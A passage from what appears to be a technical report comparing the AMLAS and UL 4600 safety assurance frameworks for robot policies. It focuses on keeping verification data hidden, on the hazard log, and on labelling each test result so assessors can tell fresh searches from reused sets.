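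AMLAS comes closest to the principle behind a held-out search. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data hidden from developers, because a developer can fix one failing sample without fixing the class of failure it belongs to. They also require a log of how the testers kept the data hidden, and a repeat of the deployment process for every update. However, they focus on offline supervised learning and treat verification data as a prepared set. If a developer collects that set by searching the base policy and reuses it after retraining, the result is only a set-aside test. The developer can avoid this by requiring a new search against each retrained policy.

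UL 4600 covers the whole safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* describes as structured claims, argument and evidence that the developer maintains throughout the system's life. The standard also covers updates, imperfect simulators and incomplete or biased test data, so an assessor could reasonably object to a reused search. According to a summary by ANSI, the US standards institute, UL 4600 specifically requires a hazard log, where a robot developer could record each group of failures.

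The standard is for vehicles, though, and it leaves the choice of test to the developer. UL's *Intent and key principles* says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's principal contributors, adds that the independent assessor may work for the developer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The developer doesn't have to publish any of it, and the assessment report states how far the case conforms but not what it contains. A robot developer who follows UL 4600 should therefore attach the full search report to the safety case and label each result as a repeat test, set-aside test, fresh search or adaptive search. Otherwise, an assessor could find the evidence complete and traceable without noticing that the policy had trained on every failure in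 it.
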